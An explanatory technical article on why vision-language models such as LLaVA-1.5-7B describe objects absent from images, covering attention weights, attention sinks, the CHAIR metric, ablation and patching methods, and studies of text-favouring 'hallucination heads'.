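# Attention heads that favour text in vision-language models, and why models describe images they are not attending to

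## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an attention weight measures

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to a language model already trained on text alone. It can describe a photograph or answer questions about it, but sometimes it describes things that are not there. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) print a caption that the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for a photograph of a white dog playing with a frisbee in a field. The caption is right about the dog, the frisbee and the grass, but it also describes a bench in the background, to the left, that is not in the photograph, and suggests that spectators might use it.

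The error could have happened in two ways. The information that this part of the field is empty may never have reached the computation that produced the word "bench", or it may have arrived but counted for less than expectations built up from the preceding words. The difference matters for repairing the model, because directing more attention to the image might fix the first fault but not the second. Researchers often try to tell which fault occurred by inspecting attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes at each step. Whether that works depends on what those weights measure.

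### The parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B

Many of the relevant experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model is small and old by present standards, but its design is among the simplest for a vision-language model, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) still chose it for their main analysis in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*.

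LLaVA has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a decoder. The image encoder is CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts from the web. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into 24 rows of 24 square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which makes 576 vectors. The connector, a two-layer neural network, maps each of these to a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The 576 mapped vectors are the image tokens. The decoder is the language model that generates the text. It began as Vicuna-7B, a text-only chat model, which is therefore LLaVA's base language model.

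The decoder receives everything as one sequence. The sequence starts with the system prompt, a fixed preamble about a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, followed by the 576 image tokens, the user's request ("Please describe this image in detail") and whatever the model has written so far. The decoder predicts the next word or word piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Yang and colleagues cap answers at 128 tokens, so in their tests the image tokens outnumber the text tokens in the request and answer by about four to one even at the end of a long caption.

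The sequence passes through the decoder's 32 layers. Each layer contains 32 attention heads (1,024 in the whole model) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

### How a head divides its attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave attention the form that LLaVA uses. In each head, three learned matrices turn every token into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the query of the current token and computes its dot product with the key of each available token, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides this number by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors (128 in LLaVA), because dot products of long vectors would otherwise grow too large. The results are the scores. The softmax function turns scores into weights by raising e to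 the power of each score and dividing by the total. Last, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For a whole sequence at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. A toy example with two image tokens, two text tokens and invented scores shows the effect.

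| Token | Score | Weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token A | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Image token B | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Text token C | 2 | 0.53 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Text token D | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |

The head's image attention, the sum of its weights on image tokens, is initially 0.27, and its text attention is 0.73. If the score of text token C rises by one point, image attention drops to 0.14, even though neither image token's score has changed. This happens because any weight the text gains comes from the image. Low image attention can therefore mean either that the image tokens scored low or that they scored high but the text scored higher.

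A token's contribution to the head's output also depends on its value. Suppose, for simplicity, that each value is a single number: 10 for image token A, 4 for image token B, 0.1 for text token C and 1 for text token D. With the original weights, the head's output is about 2.5, and the image tokens supply about 90 percent of it with 27 percent of the attention. Real value vectors have 128 entries, which can cancel one another, but a token's weight still differs from its contribution. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, interpret a weight as the extent to which the model attends to one token while processing another. The formula supports little beyond that reading, because a weight measures a token's share in the mixture, not the mixture's effect on the answer.

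### What travels from token to token

A token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax converts to a weight of zero. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) explains that when the image comes before the request, information can flow from the image to the request and the answer, and from the request to the answer, but never in the reverse direction. The vectors of LLaVA's image tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks after the image.

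Each token has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes updates from this vector and adds them back to it, first from the attention heads and then from the MLP. At any depth, the running vector is therefore the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Heads in the same layer work independently and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to study or remove one head at a time. After layer 32, the model converts the last token's running vector into a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary, including "bench".

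An MLP handles one token at a time, so only attention heads move information between tokens. Any information from the photograph that affects the caption must therefore pass through at least one head. It can take a direct pathway, from the image tokens, or a text-mediated pathway, by way of text tokens. For example, one head can copy image information into the running vector of a word in the request, and a head in a later layer can read it there. The later head's weight on that word counts as text attention, even if the information it reads is about the dog.

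### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a great deal of attention but carry very little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink by this mismatch, not by high attention alone. One practical test flags a token as a sink when the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a very large factor, such as 1,000. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax forces the attention weights to sum to one even when nothing earlier in the sequence matches a query well, so the excess weight collects on a few tokens where it does little harm.

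In language models the usual sink is the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that, on inputs of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest layers. Vision-language models inherit such text sinks from the language model and have further ones among the image tokens, typically on patches with little content.

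LLaVA's first token is a sink and belongs to the system prompt, so Yang and colleagues leave the system prompt out of their comparison. Their text attention covers the request and the answer so far, and their image attention covers the 576 image tokens, so the two usually add up to less than one. If a head puts 0.50 on the system prompt, 0.40 on text and 0.10 on the image, its text attention is four times its image attention, and half of its total attention is left out of the comparison. Sinks among the image tokens are still counted, so a fairly high image attention can come partly from patches of blank background.

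### The two stages of training

The usual two-stage training recipe comes from the first LLaVA model, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. In the first stage, connector alignment, they froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on images paired with captions, until the language model could produce the caption from the connector's output. They compare this to training a tokenizer for images. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model to answer requests about images.

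For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage used 558,000 image-text pairs and took about 6 hours on eight GPUs. The second used 665,000 samples and took about 20 hours. Roughly 40,000 of those samples are conversations without images. Another 158,000 come from the first LLaVA. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers for these from human captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images.

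Both training stages raise the probability of each token of the correct answer, given the image, the request and the earlier tokens of that answer. The training objective scores only these predictions. When the earlier words are enough to predict the next one, the model can predict it without using the image, and its decoder has already been trained extensively to predict words from earlier words.

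### Hallucination, the language prior and CHAIR

The bench is a hallucination, meaning content in an answer that the image does not support. Absent objects are the most common kind and the easiest to count, but a wrong colour or an invented action would also qualify. An answer is grounded when it depends on what the image shows, so that a relevant change in the image would change the words. An answer can be true by luck without being grounded. For example, a model that writes "green grass" under every photograph of a lawn will mostly be right, but the phrase is not grounded because the model would write it even if the grass were brown.

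The luck comes from the language prior, which is what a model expects from patterns in text alone. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, describe it as memory for which words "go together". One of their examples is a caption of a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", where the fork is invented. A model they trained on captions alone ranked "fork" first as the last word of that sentence. A model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

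The same authors devised CHAIR, the standard count of invented objects. It comes in two versions:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Rohrbach and colleagues give two captions for one photograph. The first describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. The second mentions only the woman and the phone, which are both there. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain an invented object, here one of two, or 50 percent. CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented, here one of five, or 20 percent.

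CHAIR determines which objects are real using COCO, a collection of photographs with object outlines and captions made by people. The metric covers 80 types of object, matches words to types with a list of synonyms ("player" counts as "person"), and counts an object as real if either the outlines or the captions include it. This makes it easy to run and repeatable, but fairly narrow. It does not count objects outside the 80 types, or wrong colours or numbers. Kaduri and colleagues object that COCO's annotations rarely cover everything in a picture, so a real object that the annotators missed counts as invented. A model can also improve its score by mentioning less, so a CHAIR score should be read alongside some check on caption quality.

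### Tools for testing causes

Attention weights and CHAIR scores describe what a model does. To find out which component causes a behaviour, researchers change something inside the model and compare its outputs with and without the change.

Ablation switches off one component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. One can then see whether the probability of "bench" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers use ablation to identify hallucination heads, whose removal lowers the probability of invented objects more than that of real ones.

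Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to certain others without removing any of the model's components. For example, it can stop the words of the answer from attending to the image tokens. It sets the scores between those tokens to minus infinity before softmax, as the causal mask does, so softmax spreads the weight that the blocked tokens would have received over the remaining ones.

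Causal patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another. A researcher runs the model on a photograph with a bench, saves its internal states, then runs it on a photograph without a bench and overwrites selected states with the saved ones. If the second answer now includes a bench, those states were sufficient to make the model report one. Copying states from the run without the bench into the run with it tests whether they were necessary. Both tests trace only the difference between the two photographs, so if a field appears in both, they will not identify the states that represent it.

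## Finding the heads that produce invented objects

Any of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B could have contributed to the bench that the model invented in its caption of the dog. Yang and colleagues used ablation to find the heads that contribute most to such errors. They removed one component at a time and measured how much the probability of invented objects fell.

### Scoring a component by removing it

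They had the model write detailed captions for 1,500 photographs from COCO's training set. They marked an object word as real if it matched COCO's labels for the photograph and as invented if it did not. Then they compared the probability of each object word with and without the component, keeping the image, the request and the preceding words of the caption the same, so that any difference came from the component.

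The influence score of a component c is the average of this difference over the m invented words:

I(c) = (1/m) Σ [P(word | image, request, earlier words) − P₋c(word | image, request, earlier words)]

P is the probability in the full model, and P₋c is the probability when the output of c is set to zero. A score of 0.01 means that removing c lowers the probability of an invented word by one percentage point on average.

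Yang and colleagues first scored each layer's MLP as one module and each layer's attention heads together as another. On average, removing an attention module lowered the probability of invented words about 3.5 times as much as removing an MLP, although attention modules have only half as many parameters. They infer that hallucination often stems from what the model attends to. This is weak evidence, because the score at this stage covers only invented words, and attention modules might matter just as much for objects that are in the image, such as "dog" and "frisbee".

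Single heads raise the same difficulty. A head can serve several functions, and one that helps with every noun will have a high influence score without having anything particular to do with errors. Yang and colleagues therefore compute the influence score a second time, over the real object words, and subtract:

contrastive score = influence on invented words − influence on real words

The table works this out for two heads, with made-up probabilities.

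| Object word | Full model | Without head A | Fall | Without head B | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bench (invented) | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.012 | 0.385 | 0.015 |
| chair (invented) | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.237 | 0.013 |
| dog (real) | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.002 | 0.885 | 0.015 |
| frisbee (real) | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.004 | 0.837 | 0.013 |

Removing head A lowers invented words by 0.010 on average and real words by 0.003, so its contrastive score is 0.007. Head B has more influence on invented words, but its score is zero because removing it lowers invented and real words equally, by 0.014. A negative score means that removing the head lowers real words more than invented ones. Actual scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B are similarly small, mostly within one percentage point of zero, so no single head accounts for much of the problem.

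The subtraction improves the choice of heads. Yang and colleagues picked the top 20 heads by each score and switched off their attention to text whenever it grew too large. This lowered the model's CHAIR-S from 51.8 percent to 41.8 percent with the heads picked by plain influence score, and to 29.6 percent with those picked by contrastive score.

### Where the heads are

The 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores, which Yang and colleagues call hallucination heads, lie mainly in the middle and deep layers. The 20 heads with the lowest scores, whose removal most impairs the model's naming of real objects, lie mainly in the same layers, so a head's depth is a poor guide to which kind it is.

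A likely reason is that the middle layers contribute heavily to naming objects, whether or not the objects are in the image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, computed the image attention of object words in captions of 2,000 photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26, and in layers 5 to 18 it was lower for invented objects than for real ones. This correlation identifies layers that handle image information, but it does not show whether low image attention there causes the error or merely accompanies it.

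In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tested location more directly by comparing different heads in the same layers. They ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how far their image attention dropped around invented words, and made a shortlist. They then ablated heads one at a time, including some not on the shortlist, and kept the 32 whose removal changed the log probability of invented words most. These were spread over 19 layers. They trained a small add-on that could change only those 32 heads, and an identical one for 32 random heads with the same number in each layer. On 200 new photographs, CHAIR-S was 10 percent with the selected heads and 40 percent with the random ones, which was no better than the unmodified model.

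So the choice of heads within a layer matters a great deal. It is less clear that the selected heads made the model attend more closely to the image. The training examples rewarded short human captions over the model's own, and shorter captions make fewer claims that could be wrong. In a larger test on 400 photographs, the same add-on cut the average caption from 61 words to 28.

Other work also finds that heads in the same layer do different things. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) used causal patching to find the heads that matter for locating an object and those that matter for judging spatial relations. The two tasks depend on similar layers but largely different heads. The important heads are in the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-VL. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between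 LLaVA and InternVL. Yang and colleagues found their heads in the middle and deep layers, but it would be risky to assume that such heads are in the same layers in other models.

### How stable the ranking is

Yang and colleagues checked whether the ranking depends on details of the procedure. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the heads in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Scores from 500 samples had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores from 1,000, and adding samples beyond 500 changed little. Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero gave a correlation of 0.96 with the original ranking, and measuring the fall in log probability instead of probability gave 0.89.

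These high correlations make it unlikely that the ranking is an accident of the sample or of the choice of zero. But they cover all 1,024 heads, most of which score near zero, and a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the same heads rank in the top 20.

The contrastive score may also have a bias that none of these checks would reveal. Suppose removing a head lowers the logit of every object word by 0.1. A word with a probability of 0.50 then drops to about 0.475, and a word at 0.95 drops to about 0.945. If invented objects start at the lower probability and real ones at the higher, the head gets a contrastive score of 0.02 even though it affects both logits equally. Using log probabilities would widen this gap, but comparing invented and real words that start at similar probabilities would help.

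### Other models and sizes

The procedure gives similar results for MiniGPT-4, which uses a different connector that reduces each image to 32 tokens and a decoder initialized from Llama-2-7B. Its hallucination heads lie in the second half of the model. Fewer of them stand out, so when Yang and colleagues switched off heads' attention to text during generation, they chose 10 heads in MiniGPT-4, compared with 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The replication makes it unlikely that such heads exist only because LLaVA feeds 576 image tokens to Vicuna.

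They also counted the salient heads in LLaVA models of three sizes. A head is salient if its contrastive score exceeds a quarter of the highest score in that model.

| Model | Salient heads | Share of all heads | CHAIR-S of the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 42 | 4.1% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 13B | 37 | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| LLaVA 34B | 10 | 0.3% | 23.2% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to learn correct behaviour from data, while smaller ones are more prone to language bias. But they warn that they cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the models, such as the base language model, the amount and sources of training data, and how they process images. This warning applies mostly to the 34B model in the last row. The number of salient heads hardly falls from the 7B to the 13B model, which both belong to the 1.5 generation.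 It falls sharply with the 34B model, which belongs to the later 1.6 generation and takes images with four times as many pixels.

The threshold also complicates the comparison. It depends on the highest score in each model, so a single head with an unusually high score raises the threshold for all the others. A model could have few salient heads because few heads promote invented objects, or because one head promotes them far more than the rest.

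### Other ways to pick heads

Sun and colleagues start from the same subtraction but also take account of consistency. They divide the contrastive score S by the spread of the underlying falls in probability:

E = S / √(σ²_invented + σ²_real)

Each σ² is the variance of the falls over one kind of word. Suppose two heads have a contrastive score of 0.007. If the combined spread is 0.01 for one and 0.07 for the other, their values of E are 0.7 and 0.1. Dividing by the spread favours heads with a steady effect over heads that have a very large effect on a few words and none on the rest. The 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are again in the middle and upper layers, most densely in the middle.

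Sun and colleagues call the 20 lowest-scoring heads "hallucination-insensitive" and say they have little or no effect on invented words. This does not quite fit the formula, because E can be negative. The lowest scores belong to heads whose removal hurts real words more than invented ones, while a head with no effect would score zero, somewhere in the middle of the ranking.

Both methods need labels that say which objects are real. He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, propose a measure that does not. They run the model twice on the same text, once with the image and once without it, and compute how far apart the two outputs of each head are:

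VHD = ‖output with image and text − output with text only‖

The bars stand for Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors. When LLaVA-1.5 predicts the first word of a caption, a few heads have a high vision-aware head divergence and most have a very low one. To compare words, He and colleagues add up the highest values in each layer. In captions of 500 photographs, these totals were generally lower for invented objects than for correct ones, which fits the idea that the language prior contributes more to invented objects.

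Unlike the contrastive score, divergence measures how much the image affects a head, not whether the head makes the right word more likely. Some heads have a high divergence because their output grows sharply when the image is missing, and He and colleagues set the scores of these outliers to zero before choosing heads to strengthen. This lowered CHAIR-S from 36.9 to 33.3 percent in LLaVA-1.5 but made almost no difference in LLaVA-NeXT, a later model. A head can also have a high divergence without attending much to the image. Removing the image changes the running vectors of the text tokens that follow it, so a head that attends only to those tokens can still produce a different output.

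Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, use attention alone to choose which heads to suppress. For each token, their method, SPIN, ranks the heads in every layer by image attention and suppresses the lowest few. They argue that the heads behind hallucination vary with the input. Suppressing 5 percent of the heads in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B cut CHAIR-S from 44.4 to 17.4 percent, but it also lowered F1 from 77.8 to 74.6. F1 falls when a caption either invents objects or misses real ones. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) also reports that suppressing heads with little image attention reduces hallucination but shortens the answers and lowers F1.

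Low image attention does not reliably predict a head's effect. Yang and colleagues describe strong attention to text as a characteristic of hallucination heads, but they do not use it to identify them. They found that head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B relies heavily on text but does not affect whether the model invents objects, and they suggest that such heads may just keep the language fluent. Results from SPIN also suggest that low image attention is an unreliable guide. When Sarkar and colleagues selected heads by low attention to text and image tokens together, CHAIR-S was 17.6 percent, almost the same as with image attention alone.

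SPIN also appears to contradict the layer map. When Sarkar and colleagues suppressed heads only in layers 4 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S was 42.0 percent, barely below the unmodified model. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the first three layers, where Yang and colleagues found few prominent heads. The two results can both be right, because suppressing a head in layer 1 changes the input to every later layer, and SPIN never tests whether a head affects invented words more than real ones. In Qwen-VL, most of the benefit remained when Sarkar and colleagues spared the first seven layers, so the benefit does not depend on the earliest layers in every model.

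It is harder to tell whether the relevant heads change from one input to the next. Sarkar and colleagues compared several rules for choosing heads, but every rule chose them dynamically, so the comparison does not show that a fixed set would do worse. He and colleagues did test a fixed set. Choosing heads separately for each photograph lowered the CHAIR-S of LLaVA-1.5 from 49.7 to 33.3 percent, while reusing the heads chosen for one photograph lowered it only to 44.7. In LLaVA-NeXT, reusing heads raised CHAIR-S to 37.0 percent, from 29.1 with no intervention. But a set chosen from one photograph is a poor test of how well a set ranked by averaging over hundreds would work.

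In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that some heads are regularly involved when a model invents something, but that most of the change in attention occurs in other heads. They recorded how each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B divides its attention when the model names something real, then measured how far it departs from that pattern when the model invents something. The 10 percent of heads that departed most in one half of the data accounted for 21 to 33 percent of the total departure in the other half, against 10 to 12 percent by chance. They also found that the same change in attention can accompany errors when it occurs in one head and correct words when it occurs in another, and that averaging over the heads in a layer makes errors harder to predict.

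This evidence suggests that a fixed list, such as the top 20, identifies the heads that promote invented objects on average. The heads that produce a particular invented bench may be partly different. Some methods try to find the heads responsible for a specific error as it occurs. *VIB-Probe* (2026) trains a separate network to detect hallucinations from the outputs of the heads, and at each suspicious word it suppresses the heads to which the detector's output is most sensitive. The weakness is that a head can strongly affect the detector's output but have little effect on the model's choice of word.

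### What removing one head at a time cannot show

The influence score treats each head separately, but heads can act together. Suppose either of two heads is enough to keep the probability of "bench" at 0.40, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Both heads score zero, so neither appears on the list. If two heads instead work only in combination, removing either one produces the full drop, so adding their scores counts the same effect twice. Testing every pair of heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 523,776 ablations, not counting groups of three.

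Researchers usually score heads one by one and then test a group of them together. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that repeat a false count from the user's request, ranks heads by single ablations and then removes the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 together. Yang and colleagues likewise act on their top 20 at once. Such tests show whether a chosen group works, but they cannot find redundant heads that the individual scoring missed. When a head is removed, later heads can also compensate by getting the same information from other tokens, so a small fall in probability does not prove that the removed head normally does little.

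Keeping the earlier words of the caption fixed also has a drawback. In the caption of the dog, the words before the error are "In the background, there is a". The caption then has to name something, and an empty field offers few true answers. A head that led the model to start that sentence may be as responsible for the bench as any other head, but the influence score counts only the object word, so it would miss that head.

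Finally, ablation puts the model into states that it never normally enters. No ordinary input makes a head output exactly zero, and later layers were not trained to handle that. The 0.96 correlation with average outputs is reassuring, but an average over many tokens may also be a vector that the head never produces. Patching avoids part of this problem by inserting an output that the head really produced. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses patching to study prompts that contradict the image. It takes a head's output from a run without the false statement, inserts it into a run with the statement, and sorts heads into those that drive the wrong answer and those that resist it. The combination is still artificial because the rest of the computation comes from the other run, and the result depends on which two runs the researcher compares.

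## How strongly these heads prefer text

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination heads attend mostly to text. Yang and colleagues picked these heads by ablation, without considering where their attention goes, so the preference for text does not follow from how the heads were chosen.

Yang and colleagues found that total attention to text in the hallucination heads was 4.75 times total attention to the image, so text received 83 percent of the attention they counted. In the heads with the lowest contrastive scores, the two totals differed by a factor of only 1.35.

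Sun and colleagues found a similar order with their own ranking. Text attention was 5.1 times image attention in the 20 highest-scoring heads, 2.4 times in a comparison group of average heads and 1.5 times in the 20 lowest-scoring heads.

The top figures, 4.75 and 5.1, are less comparable than they look. Yang and colleagues leave out the system prompt. Sun and colleagues' formula counts every token in the sequence as either text or image, which would put the system prompt, with its attention sink, on the text side. It also adds up the attention of every token, including the image tokens, which can attend only to the system prompt and one another. In both measurements, the heads that promote invented objects favour text more strongly than the heads that promote real ones.

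### Totals and averages per token

These ratios compare total attention weights. The preference for text is much stronger per token, because LLaVA has far more image tokens (576) than text tokens. If the request and the caption so far contain 80 text tokens, a total ratio of 4.75 means that the average text token gets 4.75 × 576 / 80, or about 34, times the weight of the average image token. The table applies the same calculation to the other ratios.

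| Heads | Text total ÷ image total | Text share | Average text token ÷ average image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination heads (Yang and colleagues) | 4.75 | 83% | 34 |
| Highest-scoring heads (Sun and colleagues) | 5.1 | 84% | 37 |
| Average heads (Sun and colleagues) | 2.4 | 71% | 17 |
| Lowest-scoring heads (Sun and colleagues) | 1.5 | 60% | 11 |
| A head with equal weight on every token | 0.14 | 12% | 1 |

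Almost any head favours text when attention is measured per token. Even a head that splits its attention equally between text and image overall gives each text token about seven times the weight of each image token. It is therefore unsurprising that Sun and colleagues found a higher average weight on text tokens in all 60 heads they compared, including those that help with real objects.

The per-token ratio can also change while the head's behaviour stays the same. A total ratio of 4.75 corresponds to a per-token ratio of 137 near the start of a caption, when there are 20 text tokens, and about 20 near the end, when there are 140. In MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, the same total ratio with 80 text tokens would give a per-token ratio of 1.9. Per-token ratios from different models, or from different points in a caption, are therefore hard to compare.

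The total attention on image tokens and on text tokens is a better guide to what a head passes on than the attention per token, because the head's output is a mixture and the totals are the shares in that mixture. The values also matter, as the toy example with four tokens showed. Small weights on individual image tokens can still add up to a large share. The white dog covers many patches, and its share of the attention is the sum over all of them, while the word "dog" may be a single token.

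### Text-favouring heads that do no harm

Average heads in this model have a ratio of 2.4, so favouring text is normal. Yang and colleagues count only 42 of the model's 1,024 heads as salient hallucination heads, so a search based on text attention alone would also pick out many heads that are not in that group.

Yang and colleagues therefore call reliance on text a symptom of hallucination heads that is not enough to identify them. Head 4 in layer 31, the harmless head from the previous section, puts very little weight on the image and has an attention map much like a hallucination head's, but it probably just keeps the text fluent.

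Much of writing a caption depends on the words already written. After "The dog is playing with a", the model has to produce a noun, and the grammar of the preceding words determines this. A head that supplies this information should attend to text. A head that uses the preceding words to choose the specific noun is a problem, because that choice should depend on the image. Both heads could have the same attention weights, because the weights show which tokens a head attends to but not what information it copies from them. Only an intervention, such as removing the head, can distinguish them.

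Individual heads may also differ widely from the group averages. A group with a ratio of 4.75 could contain a few heads that ignore the image almost completely and others that divide their attention fairly evenly between text and image.

### Heads that attend to the image

Some heads favour the image instead. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that reliably attend to image tokens in nine models, most of them versions of LLaVA. They asked the models to count things in pictures, using questions whose answer was a single digit from 1 to 7. The digit is the first token of the answer, so no earlier answer words compete for attention. They averaged each head's total attention to the image over 5,700 questions.

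Image attention was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in the intermediate layers and then tapered off, although a few heads near the output also attended strongly to the image. Models in the same family had largely the same image-attending heads, with correlations above 0.8, while the correlation between families was below 0.1. A list of these heads made for LLaVA therefore doesn't help with a model built on a different base.

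The set of heads also depends on the question. Drawing a box around the relevant objects hardly changed the heads' attention, but naming the object in the question made some otherwise inactive heads attend to the image, including head 12 in layer 30. On two standard benchmarks with simpler questions, the distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers.

To choose heads for removal, Bi and colleagues combined image attention with a concentration score:

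C = 1 − H / log N

H is the entropy of the head's attention, which measures how widely the weights are spread, and N is the number of tokens. C is 0 when every token gets the same weight and 1 when one token gets all the weight. They then removed 20 heads at a time from two 7B versions of LLaVA and measured accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Part of the decoder | Loss without the 20 top-ranked heads | Loss without 20 random heads |
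|---|---|---|
| First third of the layers | 20 to 30 points | 2 to 4 points |
| Middle third | 10 to 15 points | 1 to 3 points |
| Last third | 0 to 7 points | 0 to 2 points |

The gap between the top-ranked and the random heads suggests that ranking heads by image attention identifies ones that matter for these tasks. It is less clear that they matter for vision in particular. One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so a model that guessed without using the picture would score about 50 percent. When Bi and colleagues removed the top 50 heads in the first third of the layers, accuracy on POPE fell below 20 percent. Losing the ability to use the picture would not by itself push accuracy so far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, as one might expect after so much damage to layers that all later ones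 depend on.

Text-favouring and image-attending heads therefore both occur at many depths. The image-attending heads whose removal does the most damage are in the early layers, where Yang and colleagues found few prominent hallucination heads. The middle layers contain both kinds, and the deep layers contain mostly text-favouring heads, plus a few that attend to the image again.

High image attention is also no guarantee that a head attends to the right part of the image. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, studied questions about written words in photographs, for which annotators had marked the region that holds the answer. They measured focus with this ratio:

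relevant region attention ratio = average weight on tokens in the region / average weight on all image tokens

If the region covers 24 of 576 image tokens and receives an eighth of the image attention, the ratio of its attention share to its token share is 3. In five models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads with more image attention generally spread it over more of the picture, with correlations above 0.9. But the heads that focused best on the relevant region had both high image attention and low entropy. Selecting heads by both measures found the region more reliably than selecting them by image attention alone.

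### How the balance shifts as the answer grows

The later an object word appears in a caption, the less it attends to the image. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B on captions of 5,000 photographs, averaging attention to the 20 most attended image patches over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Attention declined for both real and invented objects. One obvious reason is the growing number of text tokens, and a later section discusses the causes.

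This decline distorts comparisons between real and invented objects, because models tend to name real objects early and invented ones late. The table shows the effect with made-up numbers.

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average over all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (80% early, 20% late) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Invented objects (20% early, 80% late) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

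Invented objects get more image attention than real ones at either position, but less on average, because most of them come late, where image attention is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Zohrabi and colleagues found it in the real data. Real objects had higher image attention over all mentions, but invented objects had as much or more at most positions.

Repetition adds a second distortion. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than in later mentions, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

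This weakens the finding of Jiang and colleagues, described in the previous section, that image attention in layers 5 to 18 is lower for invented objects. The difference exists, but most of it seems to come from where and how often the objects appear. However, the result averages over all heads in a layer, so it doesn't show whether the 20 hallucination heads, or any other small group, behave differently when the model invents something.

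The evidence on reasoning is more limited. Peng and colleagues gave seven models 1,450 questions about text in photographs, asking for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. Asking for reasoning lowered both the relevant region attention ratio and accuracy. A third prompt, which directed the model to the relevant region, raised both. But they measured attention from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so the experiment compares prompts and does not track attention as a chain of thought grows. For that, they rely on an earlier finding that longer chains reduce total attention to the image.

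### Attention to the model's own words as a warning sign

If models invent objects because they rely too much on the preceding words, attention to those words should predict the inventions. Sun and colleagues looked for single tokens that attract too much attention. They divided each token's share of attention by its share of the information about the next token. In one LLaVA caption, a line break reached a ratio of 98, above their threshold of 21, and the invented words "car" and "vehicles" followed soon after. They report that in four models, at least one token above this threshold typically appears within the 15 tokens before an invented object. But most LLaVA captions have a line break somewhere in the middle, and invented objects cluster in the later part, so some would follow a line break even if it had no influence on them.

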